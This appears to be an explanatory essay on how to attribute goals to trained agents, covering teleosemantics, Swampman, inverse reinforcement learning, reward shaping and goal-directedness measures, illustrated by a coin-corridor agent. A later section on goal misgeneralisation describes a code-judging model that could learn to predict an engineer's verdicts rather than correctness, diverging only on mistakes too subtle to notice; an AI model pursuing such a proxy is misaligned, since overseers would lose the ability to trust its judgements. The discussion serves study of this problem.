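Millikan says the signal represents food, because the system that uses it to feed the frog succeeds only when food is there. But success also requires that the fly be free of disease and that the frog survive its meal, and critics say Millikan's theory would have to include all these conditions in what the signal represents. In the corridor, the equivalent would be something like "a coin, with the reward program working and nobody interrupting the run".

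Neander holds that a frog's visual system represents small, dark, moving things, because the system cannot detect nutrition and so selection cannot have favoured it for responding to nutrition. Her theory is about perception rather than goals, but a similar rule would favour reaching the right-hand end of the corridor as the agent's goal. The agent can see where the coin is, but training never favoured any response to the coin's position, because the position never changed.

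Neander's approach has the opposite problem, because some candidates, such as the pattern of light on the frog's retina, are even closer to the response. Neander replies that the frog responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round. Bergman reports that many critics think this reply fails.

Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu tests Millikan's choice. Kimu are imaginary colour-blind animals. A mutation lets some of them see red, which they enjoy, so each morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the brain state that red produces in a kimu represents the absence of snorf. Yet kimu may never have seen a snorf, and they will eagerly join a crowd of snorf if somebody plants a red flag there.

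Millikan accepts this result, and distinguishes what a state represents from what causes it. But to predict where the kimu will go, we need the description "red" rather than "the absence of snorf". In the corridor, moving the coin to cell 1 has the same effect as planting the flag. Someone could insist that the agent's habit is for touching coins, but they would need a different description to predict its next step.

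Bergman proposes that we stop trying to choose. Bergman thinks the content of the frog's state is indeterminate, much as the word "bald" is vague, and that this best explains why philosophers cannot agree even on what a successful theory should say about the frog. Bergman argues that human beliefs and desires need not be indeterminate too, because we use them in inference. Indeterminacy seems right for a corridor agent that follows a list, because it gives us no reason to prefer one link of the chain. For an agent that plans a route, the way it uses its target might narrow the choice.

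### A duplicate with no past

The best-known objection to historical theories comes from a thought experiment by Donald Davidson. Particles in a swamp collide and by chance form an exact physical double of Davidson. Davidson's friends notice no difference, but this Swampman has no evolutionary past and has never learned anything. According to the selected-effects theory, his brain states have no functions, so he has no beliefs or desires. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of the author's colleagues, in which this case was the main reason they had not adopted the theory.

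Some defenders argue that the appearance of design misleads us. Dretske imagines a storm in a junkyard that produces a duplicate of an old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" does not move with the level in the tank. We might call the gauge broken, but nobody designed it to measure anything. Perhaps we make the same mistake when we attribute beliefs to Swampman.

Others compare the theory to the discovery that water is H₂O. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different composition would not be water, even if it seemed natural to call it water. Similarly, Swampman's states could resemble beliefs without being beliefs. Whether they are beliefs depends on which theory best explains the beliefs of real creatures, not on our first reaction to Swampman.

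A third group gives history a smaller role. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, argues that Swampman's states soon gain content from whatever keeps their structures in place. On Shea's account, Swampman also gains functions once he has learned from feedback or acted in ways that keep him alive. The philosopher Rosa Cao proposes that the forces that do the selecting matter, rather than the past selection.

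These replies work better for Swampman than for software. Suppose a random-number generator happens to produce the corridor agent's parameters, and somebody freezes them and runs the agent. Unlike Swampman, who starts learning at once, this agent will never learn. On Butlin's account, it has no goal and never will, although it moves exactly as the trained agent does. Its owners might give it a function by choosing to keep it because it fetches coins, as Dennett thinks a new owner's choice did for the two-bitser in Panama, but that function would not come from learning.

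### Copies and later training

Unlike a network whose weights match a trained network's by chance, a copy has its parameters because training kept them in the original. Bergman defines functional norms by what an entity's ancestors did that helped their lineage persist. If copying counts as descent, a copy can inherit the original's function.

Butlin is less clear about whether copies of a trained system have goals. Butlin says that the claims about agency apply to particular implementations of an algorithm, not to the algorithm itself, and a newly installed copy has undergone no training. Taken strictly, this implies that most commercial AI systems have no goals, since companies usually train one model and then run many copies of it on other machines. It is more plausible to count the original's training as part of each copy's history.

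But then the method of copying matters. Copying the corridor agent's file would pass on its goal, while training another network to imitate its moves would not, even if both methods produced the same parameters. Millikan's theory might treat the two methods alike, since it relies on a broad sense of reproduction.

When an agent is trained in several stages, it is unclear which stages determine its goals. Penguins' flippers evolved from forelimbs that helped their ancestors fly, but flippers are not for flying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "modern history" theories, on which recent selection determines a trait's function. On such a theory, some of a language model's features could still have the function of predicting text, while others could have gained a new function through reinforcement learning. These theories assign functions to individual features, but they don't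 provide a way to combine those functions into an objective for the whole model. They also don't predict how the order of training affects behaviour, which has to be tested by experiment.

Suppose that for 1,000 episodes the corridor program rewards the agent for touching the coin, and for the next 1,000 it rewards the agent for reaching cell 5, with the coin still there. The agent already goes right almost every time by the second stage, so that stage barely changes it. If the agent still sometimes steps left at random, training keeps those steps rare, just as natural selection removes harmful mutations. On a modern-history view, the habit of going right is then for reaching cell 5. If the agent never steps left, training has no alternatives to select between. One proposal for such cases is that a trait keeps its old function as long as it remains useful, so the habit would still be for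 touching the coin. The function of the habit would then depend on whether the agent made a few random mistakes in the second stage.

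## Inferring an objective from behaviour

If somebody finds the corridor agent on an old disk, with no record of who trained it or on what reward, they can still run it and watch what it does. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with a policy, or with recordings of an agent following one, and looks for the reward function the agent is pursuing, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that earns a high return.

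According to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether an observer could recover a controller's cost function from its optimal behaviour. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell wrote one of the earliest machine learning papers on the subject in 2000. An observer who only wants to imitate an agent in familiar surroundings can copy its policy, so the purpose of inferring its reward is to predict what it will do when the surroundings change.

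### Many rewards for one policy

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) consider an observer who knows the environment, including what every action does, and sees a policy that is optimal in it. The basic problem is to determine which reward functions make that policy optimal. Ng and Russell proved that these are exactly the reward functions that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, one for each action in each state. Each inequality requires that the agent gain nothing by taking that action once and then returning to its policy.

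Suppose the coin is in cell 5, the discount factor is 0.9, and reward depends only on which cell the agent enters. Always going right is optimal if the reward is 1 for cell 5 and 0 for the other cells. It is still optimal if the reward for cell 1 is 0.8, because from cell 2 the agent gets 0.8 by going left but a discounted reward of 0.81 by going right to cell 5. It is also optimal if the reward is 0 for cell 1 and 0.2 for cell 4. But if the reward for cell 4 is 0.3, the agent does better by moving back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever. Starting from cell 3, this gives a total discounted reward of about 1.58, compared with 1.2 for continuing to cell 5. The agent's behaviour therefore rules out some reward functions but is consistent with a whole region of others.

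Amin and Singh give several reasons why behaviour does not determine a unique reward function. A reward of 0 everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number never changes which policy is best, and neither does adding a constant to every reward in a task that never ends. They regard these last two changes as superficial, like counting in cents instead of dollars.

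The more serious problem is that two rewards can agree in the environment where we watched the agent and disagree elsewhere. The coin reward and the cell 5 reward do this, so even a complete record of the agent's behaviour in training fits both.

### Shaped rewards

Two reward functions can also pay very different amounts at each step without ever disagreeing about which policy is best. Engineers use this fact in *reward shaping*, which pays an agent for progress so that it learns faster. They choose a number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and add the following term to the reward for moving from s to s′:

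γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the potential is 0.5 in cell 4 of the corridor and 0 everywhere else. The reward for stepping from cell 3 to cell 4 rises from 0 to 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, and the reward for stepping from cell 4 to the coin falls from 1 to 1 − 0.5, or 0.5. The return from cell 3 is 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.9, the same as before. An agent that steps back from cell 4 to cell 3 loses 0.5, which is discounted to 0.45 and cancels the 0.45 it gained one step earlier. The agent therefore has no reason to step back and forth, as it would with a plain bonus of 0.3 for entering cell 4.

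The same thing happens on any route, because each potential along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign in the sum of the discounted extra terms, and so cancels out. If the potential is 0 wherever an episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. That amount is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Cao and colleagues cite a 1999 proof by Ng and colleagues that, for any potential, the shaped reward has the same optimal policies as the original reward in every environment.

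Abel and Ho hold that a reward function gets its meaning from the preference it expresses between policies. On that view, the shaped and unshaped reward functions mean the same thing, even though someone who read the shaped code might conclude that the agent was supposed to value cell 4 for its own sake. This ambiguity is harmless, because nobody needs to know which of the two an agent is "really" pursuing.

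Shaping also describes what we cannot learn from agents that choose with some randomness. Cao and colleagues study an agent that takes better actions more often, but takes every action sometimes. Its choice frequencies show how strongly it prefers one action to another, which a perfect maximiser's choices do not. Even so, for any function v from states to numbers, the following reward explains its policy π:

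f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Here λ measures how random the agent is, and v(s) is the value of state s. Suppose λ is 1 and the agent goes right from cell 3 nine times in ten. If cells 2 and 4 are equally valuable, the reward for stepping right must be about 2.2 higher than the reward for stepping left. If cell 4 is worth about 2.44 more than cell 2, the two rewards are equal. We cannot tell from the agent's choices whether it goes right because of the step's reward or the value of the cell the step leads to.

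*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for a wider class of environments. In one fixed environment, we can recover the reward only up to shaping and changes to its values in situations the agent never reaches. In the corridor, the agent never reaches the situation that matters, where the coin is in cell 1.

### Goals and planners

So far we have assumed that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They call the rule that turns a reward function into a policy a *planner*. A planner may be a perfect maximiser, but it may also be forgetful, short-sighted or perverse. A planner p and a reward function R together explain a policy π if

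p(R) = π

For any reward function, some planner maps it to the agent's policy π. For example, a planner can ignore the reward and always output π. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial, but it means that we cannot rule out any reward function from behaviour alone, even if we know what the agent would do in every situation.

Here are some ways to explain why the corridor agent always goes right:

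| Planner | Reward | The walk to an empty cell 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for going right, 0 for going left | A success |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for going right, 0 for going left | The worst possible result |
| Goes right whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | Neither a success nor a failure |
| Takes the best route, but assumes the coin is in cell 5 | 1 for touching the coin | A mistake |

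Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably rule out explanations that merely restate the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. Suppose we have the shortest program for any pair that explains π. With a few more lines, it can run the planner on the reward and so produce π. A few more lines can then turn π into a planner that always outputs π, paired with a reward of 0, or into a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does, paired with a planner that maximises immediate reward. These empty explanations are therefore always among the simplest.

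We also cannot use simplicity to determine whether the agent likes what it is doing. Given a sensible planner and reward, we can negate the reward and have the planner reverse the sign again. The policy stays the same and the program is barely longer, but the agent's preferences under this description are the opposite of those we first inferred.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proof, that the explanation people would accept for human behaviour is much longer than the empty ones. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of people's preferences would have to include the size of every such bias. This argument is weaker for a simple trained agent, because a description like "Take the best route to the coin, assuming it is in cell 5" is short. But the argument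 about adding a few lines still applies, so the empty explanations remain at least roughly as simple.

One could object that the zero-reward explanation can contain a hidden goal. Perhaps the shortest program for π works by searching for a route to a coin. If we wrap that program in a planner that ignores its official reward, the program still searches, and we have only moved the goal from the reward into the planner. This objection seems right, and it suggests that we might learn something by looking inside an agent that we can't learn from its behaviour. It doesn't help someone who has only the behaviour, since a list of moves could produce the same policy.

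The ambiguity matters when we want to help the agent or say when it has made a mistake, because both require the right pair. It doesn't affect prediction once we know the whole policy, since every pair that explains the policy makes the same predictions. Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind a machine that infers a person's preferences and then acts on them. If it chose the reversed explanation, it would try to give that person what they least want.

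Their result also affects Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a behavioural objective as the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. No such function exists until somebody specifies a planner.

### Making assumptions about the planner

Many methods assume that the agent is *noisily rational*, meaning that it chooses an option worth V with a probability proportional to exp(βV), where a higher β means that it picks the best option more reliably. A few random bad choices among many good ones then hardly change the inferred objective.

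Suppose the coin is in cell 1, β is 5, and the agent chooses between walking straight left and walking straight right. If it wants the coin, the left walk is worth 0.9 and the right walk 0, so it should go left about 99 times in 100. If it wants the right-hand end, it should go right just as often. Each walk to the right therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "right-hand end" by about 90, and two walks multiply them by about 8,000. If the agent wants the coin but wrongly assumes that it is in cell 5, it will usually walk right, and the observer will soon become almost certain of the wrong answer and grow more certain with more episodes.

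Armstrong and Mindermann raise the same problem for people, whose mistakes are often systematic rather than random. If someone keeps making the same mistake, a method that assumes random error will treat the mistake as a preference. Some researchers have responded by modelling particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. Others start from noisy rationality and let the planner adapt to the data. Both groups have to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are not learned from the behaviour. They point out that people constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes, and often agree, so people must share some such assumptions.

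Researchers can test an assumption about the planner if they can learn the goal another way. In *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues asked people to invent games in which they launched a ball at bins, portals and conveyor belts. The players wrote down how to score points, then recorded at least six attempts. The researchers' program had to infer from the attempts which of several games a person was playing. For each game, it calculated the score of a launch at every combination of 100 strengths and 360 angles, and assumed that players choose high-scoring launches more often. It also shared each score with neighbouring launches, so that a near miss would count as evidence that the player was trying to score.

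Davidson and colleagues set the amounts of sharing and randomness by fitting them to games whose rules they knew. This gives their planner an empirical basis, but it depends on players who can say what they were trying to do. The program also had a list of games that was certain to include the right one. Someone watching the corridor agent has no such list, and the agent can't say what it was trying to do. If they have the training record, they can assume that the agent is competent in the training corridor, but they can't infer from this how it plans when the coin is somewhere else.

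### Watching the agent in more environments

If a single environment cannot separate two goals, we can observe the agent in others. Amin and Singh imagine watching an agent in a maze, where it always takes the shortest path to a square x. Only x may be rewarding, or a square y may be rewarding too, and the agent may pass through y when that doesn't make the path longer. Moving the walls shows that y is also rewarding. In another maze, the agent goes to y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven, which tells us something about how rewarding each square is.

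If the experimenter can make any action lead anywhere, Amin and Singh show how to find the whole reward function, apart from its units. The method works like this:

1. **Find the best and worst states.** Pair up the states, and let the agent either stay where it is for ever or switch to the other state in its pair. One environment can contain many pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. A similar search finds the worst.
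2. **Offer a gamble in every other state.** The agent can stay where it is, or take a gamble that sends it to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise.
3. **Adjust α until the agent is indifferent.** If that happens at α = 0.3, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale where the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1.

Halving the possible range of α ten times determines a state's value to within about a thousandth. For d states and an error of at most ε, the number of environments needed grows only with log(d/ε).

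Amin and Singh also simulated a more realistic experimenter with less power, who could only put up walls in a 10 × 10 grid where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest 0. They tried many ways of inferring the rewards from a single maze, and even the best had an error of more than 5. They then proposed choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

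Later work shows that which environments are used matters, as well as how many. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example of two grids with the same features in different layouts. A reward learned from one grid works in both, but a reward learned only from the other can fail in the first. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that if actions have different enough effects across the environments, the inferred reward will work in new environments even if other rewards also fit the observed behaviour.

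Cao and colleagues need only two environments, because their agent's choice frequencies show how strong its preferences are. If the agent has the same reward function in both, and the environments differ enough in what actions do or in how much the agent discounts the future, the observer can find the reward up to a constant. For example, if the agent ignored future rewards, its choice in cell 3 would depend only on the immediate reward for each step. The observer also needs to know λ, the discount factors and the effects of the actions. If the two environments are too similar, small errors in measuring the policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

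Two environments can settle the reward, even though shaping leaves behaviour unchanged in every environment, because the two theorems attach reward to different things. Suppose somebody builds a wall between cells 3 and 4, so that going right from cell 3 leaves the agent where it is. If we recalculate the shaping term for the new outcome, the agent gets no reward for pushing against the wall. If the 0.45 belongs to the action of going right from cell 3, the agent can push against the wall for ever and get a return of 4.5. Cao and colleagues attach reward to states and actions in this second way, so a new environment can expose differences that shaping would otherwise hide.

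### A test that a false belief survives

When somebody moves the coin to cell 1 and the agent walks right, we can rule out an agent that wants the coin, sees where it is and plans well. The agent may still want the coin but wrongly believe it is in cell 5.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) provides a measure of how much such a test reveals. This measure, *goal revelation*, is the average number of bits that an observer learns about a goal from watching what happens. Suppose the agent is equally likely to want the coin or the right-hand end, and has no false beliefs. Identifying its goal then takes one bit of information. The observer learns nothing about the goal from a training episode, but gets the full bit from an episode with the coin in cell 1.

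A third possibility is that the agent wants the coin but assumes it is in cell 5. Suppose all three possibilities are equally likely. If the agent goes left, we know which one is true, but if it goes right, two equally likely possibilities remain. On average, the test therefore provides only about 0.92 of the roughly 1.58 bits needed to identify the true one.

A better test would let the episode continue after the agent reached the empty cell 5, so that it could discover that the coin wasn't there. An agent that wanted the coin might then turn round and look for it, while one that wanted the right-hand end would stay. But the test would not distinguish them if the agent that wanted the coin went on assuming it was in cell 5, whatever it saw, because that agent would stay there too.

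Amin and Singh's method excludes this kind of agent because it assumes that the agent behaves optimally in each new environment. An optimal agent takes account of every wall the experimenter moves. A trained agent with frozen parameters may instead keep doing what worked in training, and the observer would then mistake its habits for preferences.

### Knowing the goal but not the beliefs

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that we know what the agent is trying to maximise, rather than inferring it from behaviour. They also assume that the agent chooses the best action according to its own model of the world, and that it is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the training environment. We don't know how its model applies to new situations.

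Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1 and wants as many patients as possible to recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which is at level 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can observe which type a patient is. The AI will then treat people who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. The table shows two models that the AI might have learned. Each pair of numbers gives a patient's outcome under treatment 0 and then under treatment 1, where 1 means recovery.

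| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Recovery in training, both models | Recovery with the drug, model A | Recovery with the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | Level 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | Level 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | Level 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | Level 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Share who recover | | 40%, 60% | 20%, 80% | 80%, 40% |

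Both models fit the training data perfectly, and an AI that has learned either one would choose treatment 1 in training. With the drug, an AI that has learned model A still chooses treatment 1, but one that has learned model B switches to treatment 0. Knowing the AI's objective exactly is therefore not enough to predict which treatment it will choose.

We can still limit how strongly the AI will prefer one treatment. The drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure is already at level 1. They are 40% of patients, and treatment 1 cures both types while treatment 0 cures only one, which gives treatment 1 a lead of 0.2. The AI could believe anything about the other 60%, so the lead could range from −0.4, if it believes that treatment 0 cures all of them and treatment 1 none, to 0.8, if it believes the opposite. Because this range includes both positive and negative numbers, we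 can't rule out either treatment.

If 90% of patients had been at level 1 in training, and treatment 1 had the same lead of 0.2 among them, the remaining 10% could have reduced that lead only to 0.1, and we could be sure that the AI would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues prove a general condition for exactly when the training data rule out an action after such a change. The condition is easier to meet the more often the new situation occurred in training. Data from several training environments can narrow the range further. But if the AI knows only that something has changed, not what, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any action.

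The same reasoning applies in the corridor, where an agent could have entirely correct beliefs about the training corridor and any beliefs at all about what happens when the coin moves. So even if we knew that it wanted the coin, we couldn't predict which way it would go.

Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has learned to pursue something slightly different from recovery. If the AI's measure classes at least 90% of recovered patients as healthy, a looser calculation shows only that treatment 1's lead is at least −0.64. Without any assumption about how the two measures relate, the lead could be as low as −1, the lowest possible value. We can therefore make predictions with an unknown model of the world or a partly unknown goal, but each unknown makes them less precise.

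### Goals that training cannot separate

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, object that Bellot and colleagues allow only for substitute goals that are correlated with the real one. An agent might learn a goal that matches the training objective in training and has nothing to do with it elsewhere. They call the situation that allows this *goal-environment ambiguity*. Let S be the set of conditions under which the agent trains. The training environment is ambiguous between two utility functions U and Ũ if, for every condition σ in S,

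the policies that are optimal for U under σ = the policies that are optimal for Ũ under σ

The training corridor is ambiguous in this sense between the coin and cell 5. It is also ambiguous between the original reward and the shaped one, but this is harmless because the two rewards never lead to different behaviour. Friedl and colleagues therefore add a second requirement. Ũ *substantially diverges* from U if, under some condition, every policy that is best for Ũ is very bad for U. The goal of reaching cell 5 substantially diverges from the goal of getting the coin, because when the coin is in cell 1, every policy that is best for reaching cell 5 misses the coin.

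They then prove a lemma about *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new environment. Suppose a training method might produce any agent that is optimal under all the training conditions. If the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, the method might produce an agent that misgeneralises. The proof uses an agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere. The method might produce this agent because the ambiguity makes it optimal for U throughout training too. But it does very badly by U under the condition where the goals diverge.

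For example, developers might train a model to judge whether code is correct, using an engineer's verdicts as feedback. Even if every verdict in training is right, the model could learn either to judge whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would think. These two objectives lead to different answers only when the code contains a mistake too subtle for the engineer to notice.

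The lemma does not show how likely any of this is. It assumes that the training method does not favour any agent over others that do equally well, but real methods usually find some solutions more easily than others. A method that strongly favoured agents that look for coins could produce one even in the ambiguous corridor. Which of the equally successful agents a method favours depends on the algorithm and the network, and researchers have to determine this by experiment.

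The definition is also very strict, since a single exception removes the ambiguity. If the coin were in cell 1 in one training episode out of 1,000, the best policy for reaching the coin would go left in that episode, and the best policy for reaching cell 5 would not. The environment would no longer be ambiguous, so the lemma would not apply. But an agent that always went right would still earn 99.9% of the available return, so training would give it little incentive to change.

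## Goals as descriptions that predict

Inverse reinforcement learning treats behaviour as evidence of a reward function that the agent already has. Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that a system has a goal if we can reliably predict what it does by attributing that goal to it, and that there is nothing more to having one. On this view, there need not be a hidden reward function behind the behaviour.

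### Viruses, lecterns and stockbrokers

We could predict an alarm clock from its materials and the laws of physics, as we would have to if somebody filled it with liquid helium. It is usually easier to assume that the clock works as designed and will ring when it is set to ring. For a chess computer even the design may be too complicated, so we take what Dennett calls the *intentional stance*:

1. Treat the system as a rational agent.
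2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it has been able to learn.
3. Work out what it ought to want.
4. Predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants if those beliefs are true.

A chess player usually has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen have any merit. The stance rules out the rest, though it often doesn't narrow the prediction to a single move.

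Suppose we have always predicted a chess computer's moves by assuming that it wants to win, and an engineer then opens it and finds no component that looks like a desire. For Dennett, the computer still wants to win, because the predictions still work. Some philosophers instead compare having a belief to having a virus, a comparison Dennett rejects. Symptoms are good evidence of a virus, but they can mislead, because whether someone is infected is a fact about the inside of their body. If desires are like viruses, we may have been wrong about the computer.

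This seems to count too many things as having goals. The lectern in a lecture hall does what it would do if it wanted to stay where it is. Dennett excludes it because we already knew it would stay put, so saying that it wants to gives us no new predictions. The corridor agent raises a similar problem, because "it goes right" predicts its moves as well as "it wants to reach the right-hand end", and is simpler. Attributing the goal would help us predict the agent's behaviour if it kept reaching the right-hand side of mazes it had never seen, going left or up where walls made it necessary.

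Robert Nozick objected that having a goal would then depend on how clever the observer is. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle in a human body would never need to mention anyone's goals. Dennett replies that they would miss a pattern. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict each movement of the broker's fingers on the telephone. But countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market, and the Martians can't see the pattern unless they see all these movements as ways of ordering shares. Whether the stance works is an objective matter, even though we are free not to take it.

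Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, makes this more exact. A picture of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If the dots form five black bars with a few stray specks, a description of the bars plus a list of the exceptions is shorter. A pattern is real if a shorter description exists, whether or not anybody has found it. This puts Dennett between Jerry Fodor, who expected beliefs to be structures in the brain, and Richard Rorty, for whom the pattern exists only for those who see it.

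### Scoring a goal in bits

If goals are descriptions that predict, we should be able to measure how well each one predicts. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which compares predictions of an agent's behaviour based on a candidate goal with blind guesses.

A goal alone doesn't say how competent the agent is. So for every level of success that is possible, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves this level and is otherwise as random as it can be. This avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond its goal and its success. In the standard setting for reinforcement learning, the resulting policies are the noisily rational ones, with β running from perfect pursuit of the goal, through pure chance at β = 0, to perfect avoidance. The score of a policy π for a goal is

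MEG(π) = max_β E_π[ Σₜ ( log₂ π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − log₂(1/n) ) ]

Here π_β is the noisily rational policy for that goal, aₜ is the action the agent takes in state sₜ, and n is the number of actions it can choose from. The first logarithm is high when the goal makes the agent's actual choices probable. The second is the score for guessing uniformly at random.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and steps left or right. If it always steps towards the cheese, the goal of getting cheese predicts every step, and the score is one bit. If it does so 80% of the time, the best prediction gives a step towards the cheese a probability of 0.8, and the score falls to 0.28 bits. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

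The table applies the measure to the corridor agent, assuming each episode lasts two steps. Perfectly predicting two choices between left and right scores at most two bits.

| Candidate goal | Coin in cell 5 | Coin in cell 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Touch the coin | 2 bits | 0.42 bits |
| Reach the right-hand end | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Step right both times | 2 bits | 2 bits |

In the training corridor, the coin and the right-hand end necessarily get the same score. The score of 0.42 is more surprising, because the agent is walking away from the coin. Of the four possible pairs of moves, three miss a coin in cell 1. Assuming that the agent avoids coins therefore gives its actual moves a probability of 1/3, slightly better than the 1/4 from guessing. MEG scores perfect avoidance of a goal as highly as perfect pursuit. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple correction, making the score negative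 when the agent does worse than chance.

They prove that changing the units of a utility function doesn't change the score, and that an agent scores 0 for anything it can't affect. They also prove that if an agent's actions affect one thing only through another, the agent scores at least as high for some goal about the intermediate thing as for any goal about the final one. The corridor agent can affect whether it touches the coin only through the cell it ends up in. So whatever it did in the training corridor, some goal about cells would predict its behaviour at least as well as any goal about the coin.

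The measure can also be used to find which of many goals best predicts an agent's behaviour. In one experiment, an agent in a windy grid had to reach a goal region without falling off a cliff. As the region grew from one square to four, reaching it became easier, so success was weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it, and the agent's score for the true reward fell. The best score across all the goals considered stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest squares of the region, and the goal of reaching only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true reward did. By Dennett's criterion, that narrower goal is more plausibly the agent's own than the reward for which its policy was optimal.

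This search depends on which variables the observer allows goals to be about. If they include the agent's own moves, every deterministic policy gets a perfect score for the goal of doing what it does, as the last row of the table shows. If the observer leaves out something the agent really pursues, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and warn that a low score doesn't show that the agent has no goal.

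### Every policy is the best policy for something

MEG cannot represent false beliefs, because its model policies achieve their success in the real environment. An agent that wants the coin but wrongly believes it is in cell 5 therefore looks like one that avoids coins. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, let both beliefs and goals vary.

They imagine a theorist studying a robot that somebody else built for an unknown purpose. The theorist knows how the robot would respond to any sequence of sensor readings, and asks which problems its behaviour would solve optimally. Each problem is a *teleo-environment*, which takes in the robot's actions and gives back sensor readings, together with a signal of success or failure that the robot may not be able to see. If no policy has a better chance than the robot's of succeeding at least once in the teleo-environment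 ε, the theorist may treat the robot as believing that it is in ε and wanting to succeed there, whatever its real surroundings are.

Take an agent that walks right wherever the coin appears to be. The theorist may say that:

- it wants to reach the right-hand end and doesn't care about coins;
- it wants the coin, and thinks that a coin seen in cell 1 is an illusion and the real one is in cell 5;
- it thinks that a single step to the left would ruin its chances for ever.

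A description of the last kind is always available. For any deterministic policy, McGregor and colleagues construct a teleo-environment in which any departure from that policy makes success impossible, so no other policy is optimal. A policy that involves chance is never the only optimal one, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies that would do equally well. But it is still optimal in some teleo-environments, if only trivial ones, such as a world where nothing the agent does matters. We therefore can't identify real agents by asking whether their behaviour is optimal for something.

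Goals and beliefs also become entangled as a system learns. Suppose that an agent's first step succeeds nine times in ten and takes it to room X, and otherwise fails and takes it to room Y. It can't tell the rooms apart. Action A would bring another success in X, and action B a first success in Y. An agent that needs to succeed only once should choose B, since A could only help it if it had already succeeded. To an observer who didn't know this, it would seem convinced that it was in Y, although X is nine times as likely. McGregor and colleagues prove that we can keep an attribution up to date by Bayes' rule if we condition on what the system has sensed and also on its not having succeeded yet. (This can fail for systems with limited memory.)

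They see the number of permissible attributions as a strength of the framework, because the intentional stance is a choice and so is how we apply it. They also admit that they can't yet say which attributions are more natural or more useful. That is a large gap if the aim is to capture Dennett's idea, since he disqualified the lectern for just those reasons.

### Unable or unwilling

So far a poor performance counts against a goal, even if the agent was doing its best. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate what a model can do from how far it uses that ability for the goal it has been given. Their measure is

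GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the average result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. In one task, a model must build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading contains random error. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model can estimate heights well enough to build towers that average 16.8 cm, but its towers average 16.2 cm, it scores (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that is worse at estimating heights still scores 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has.

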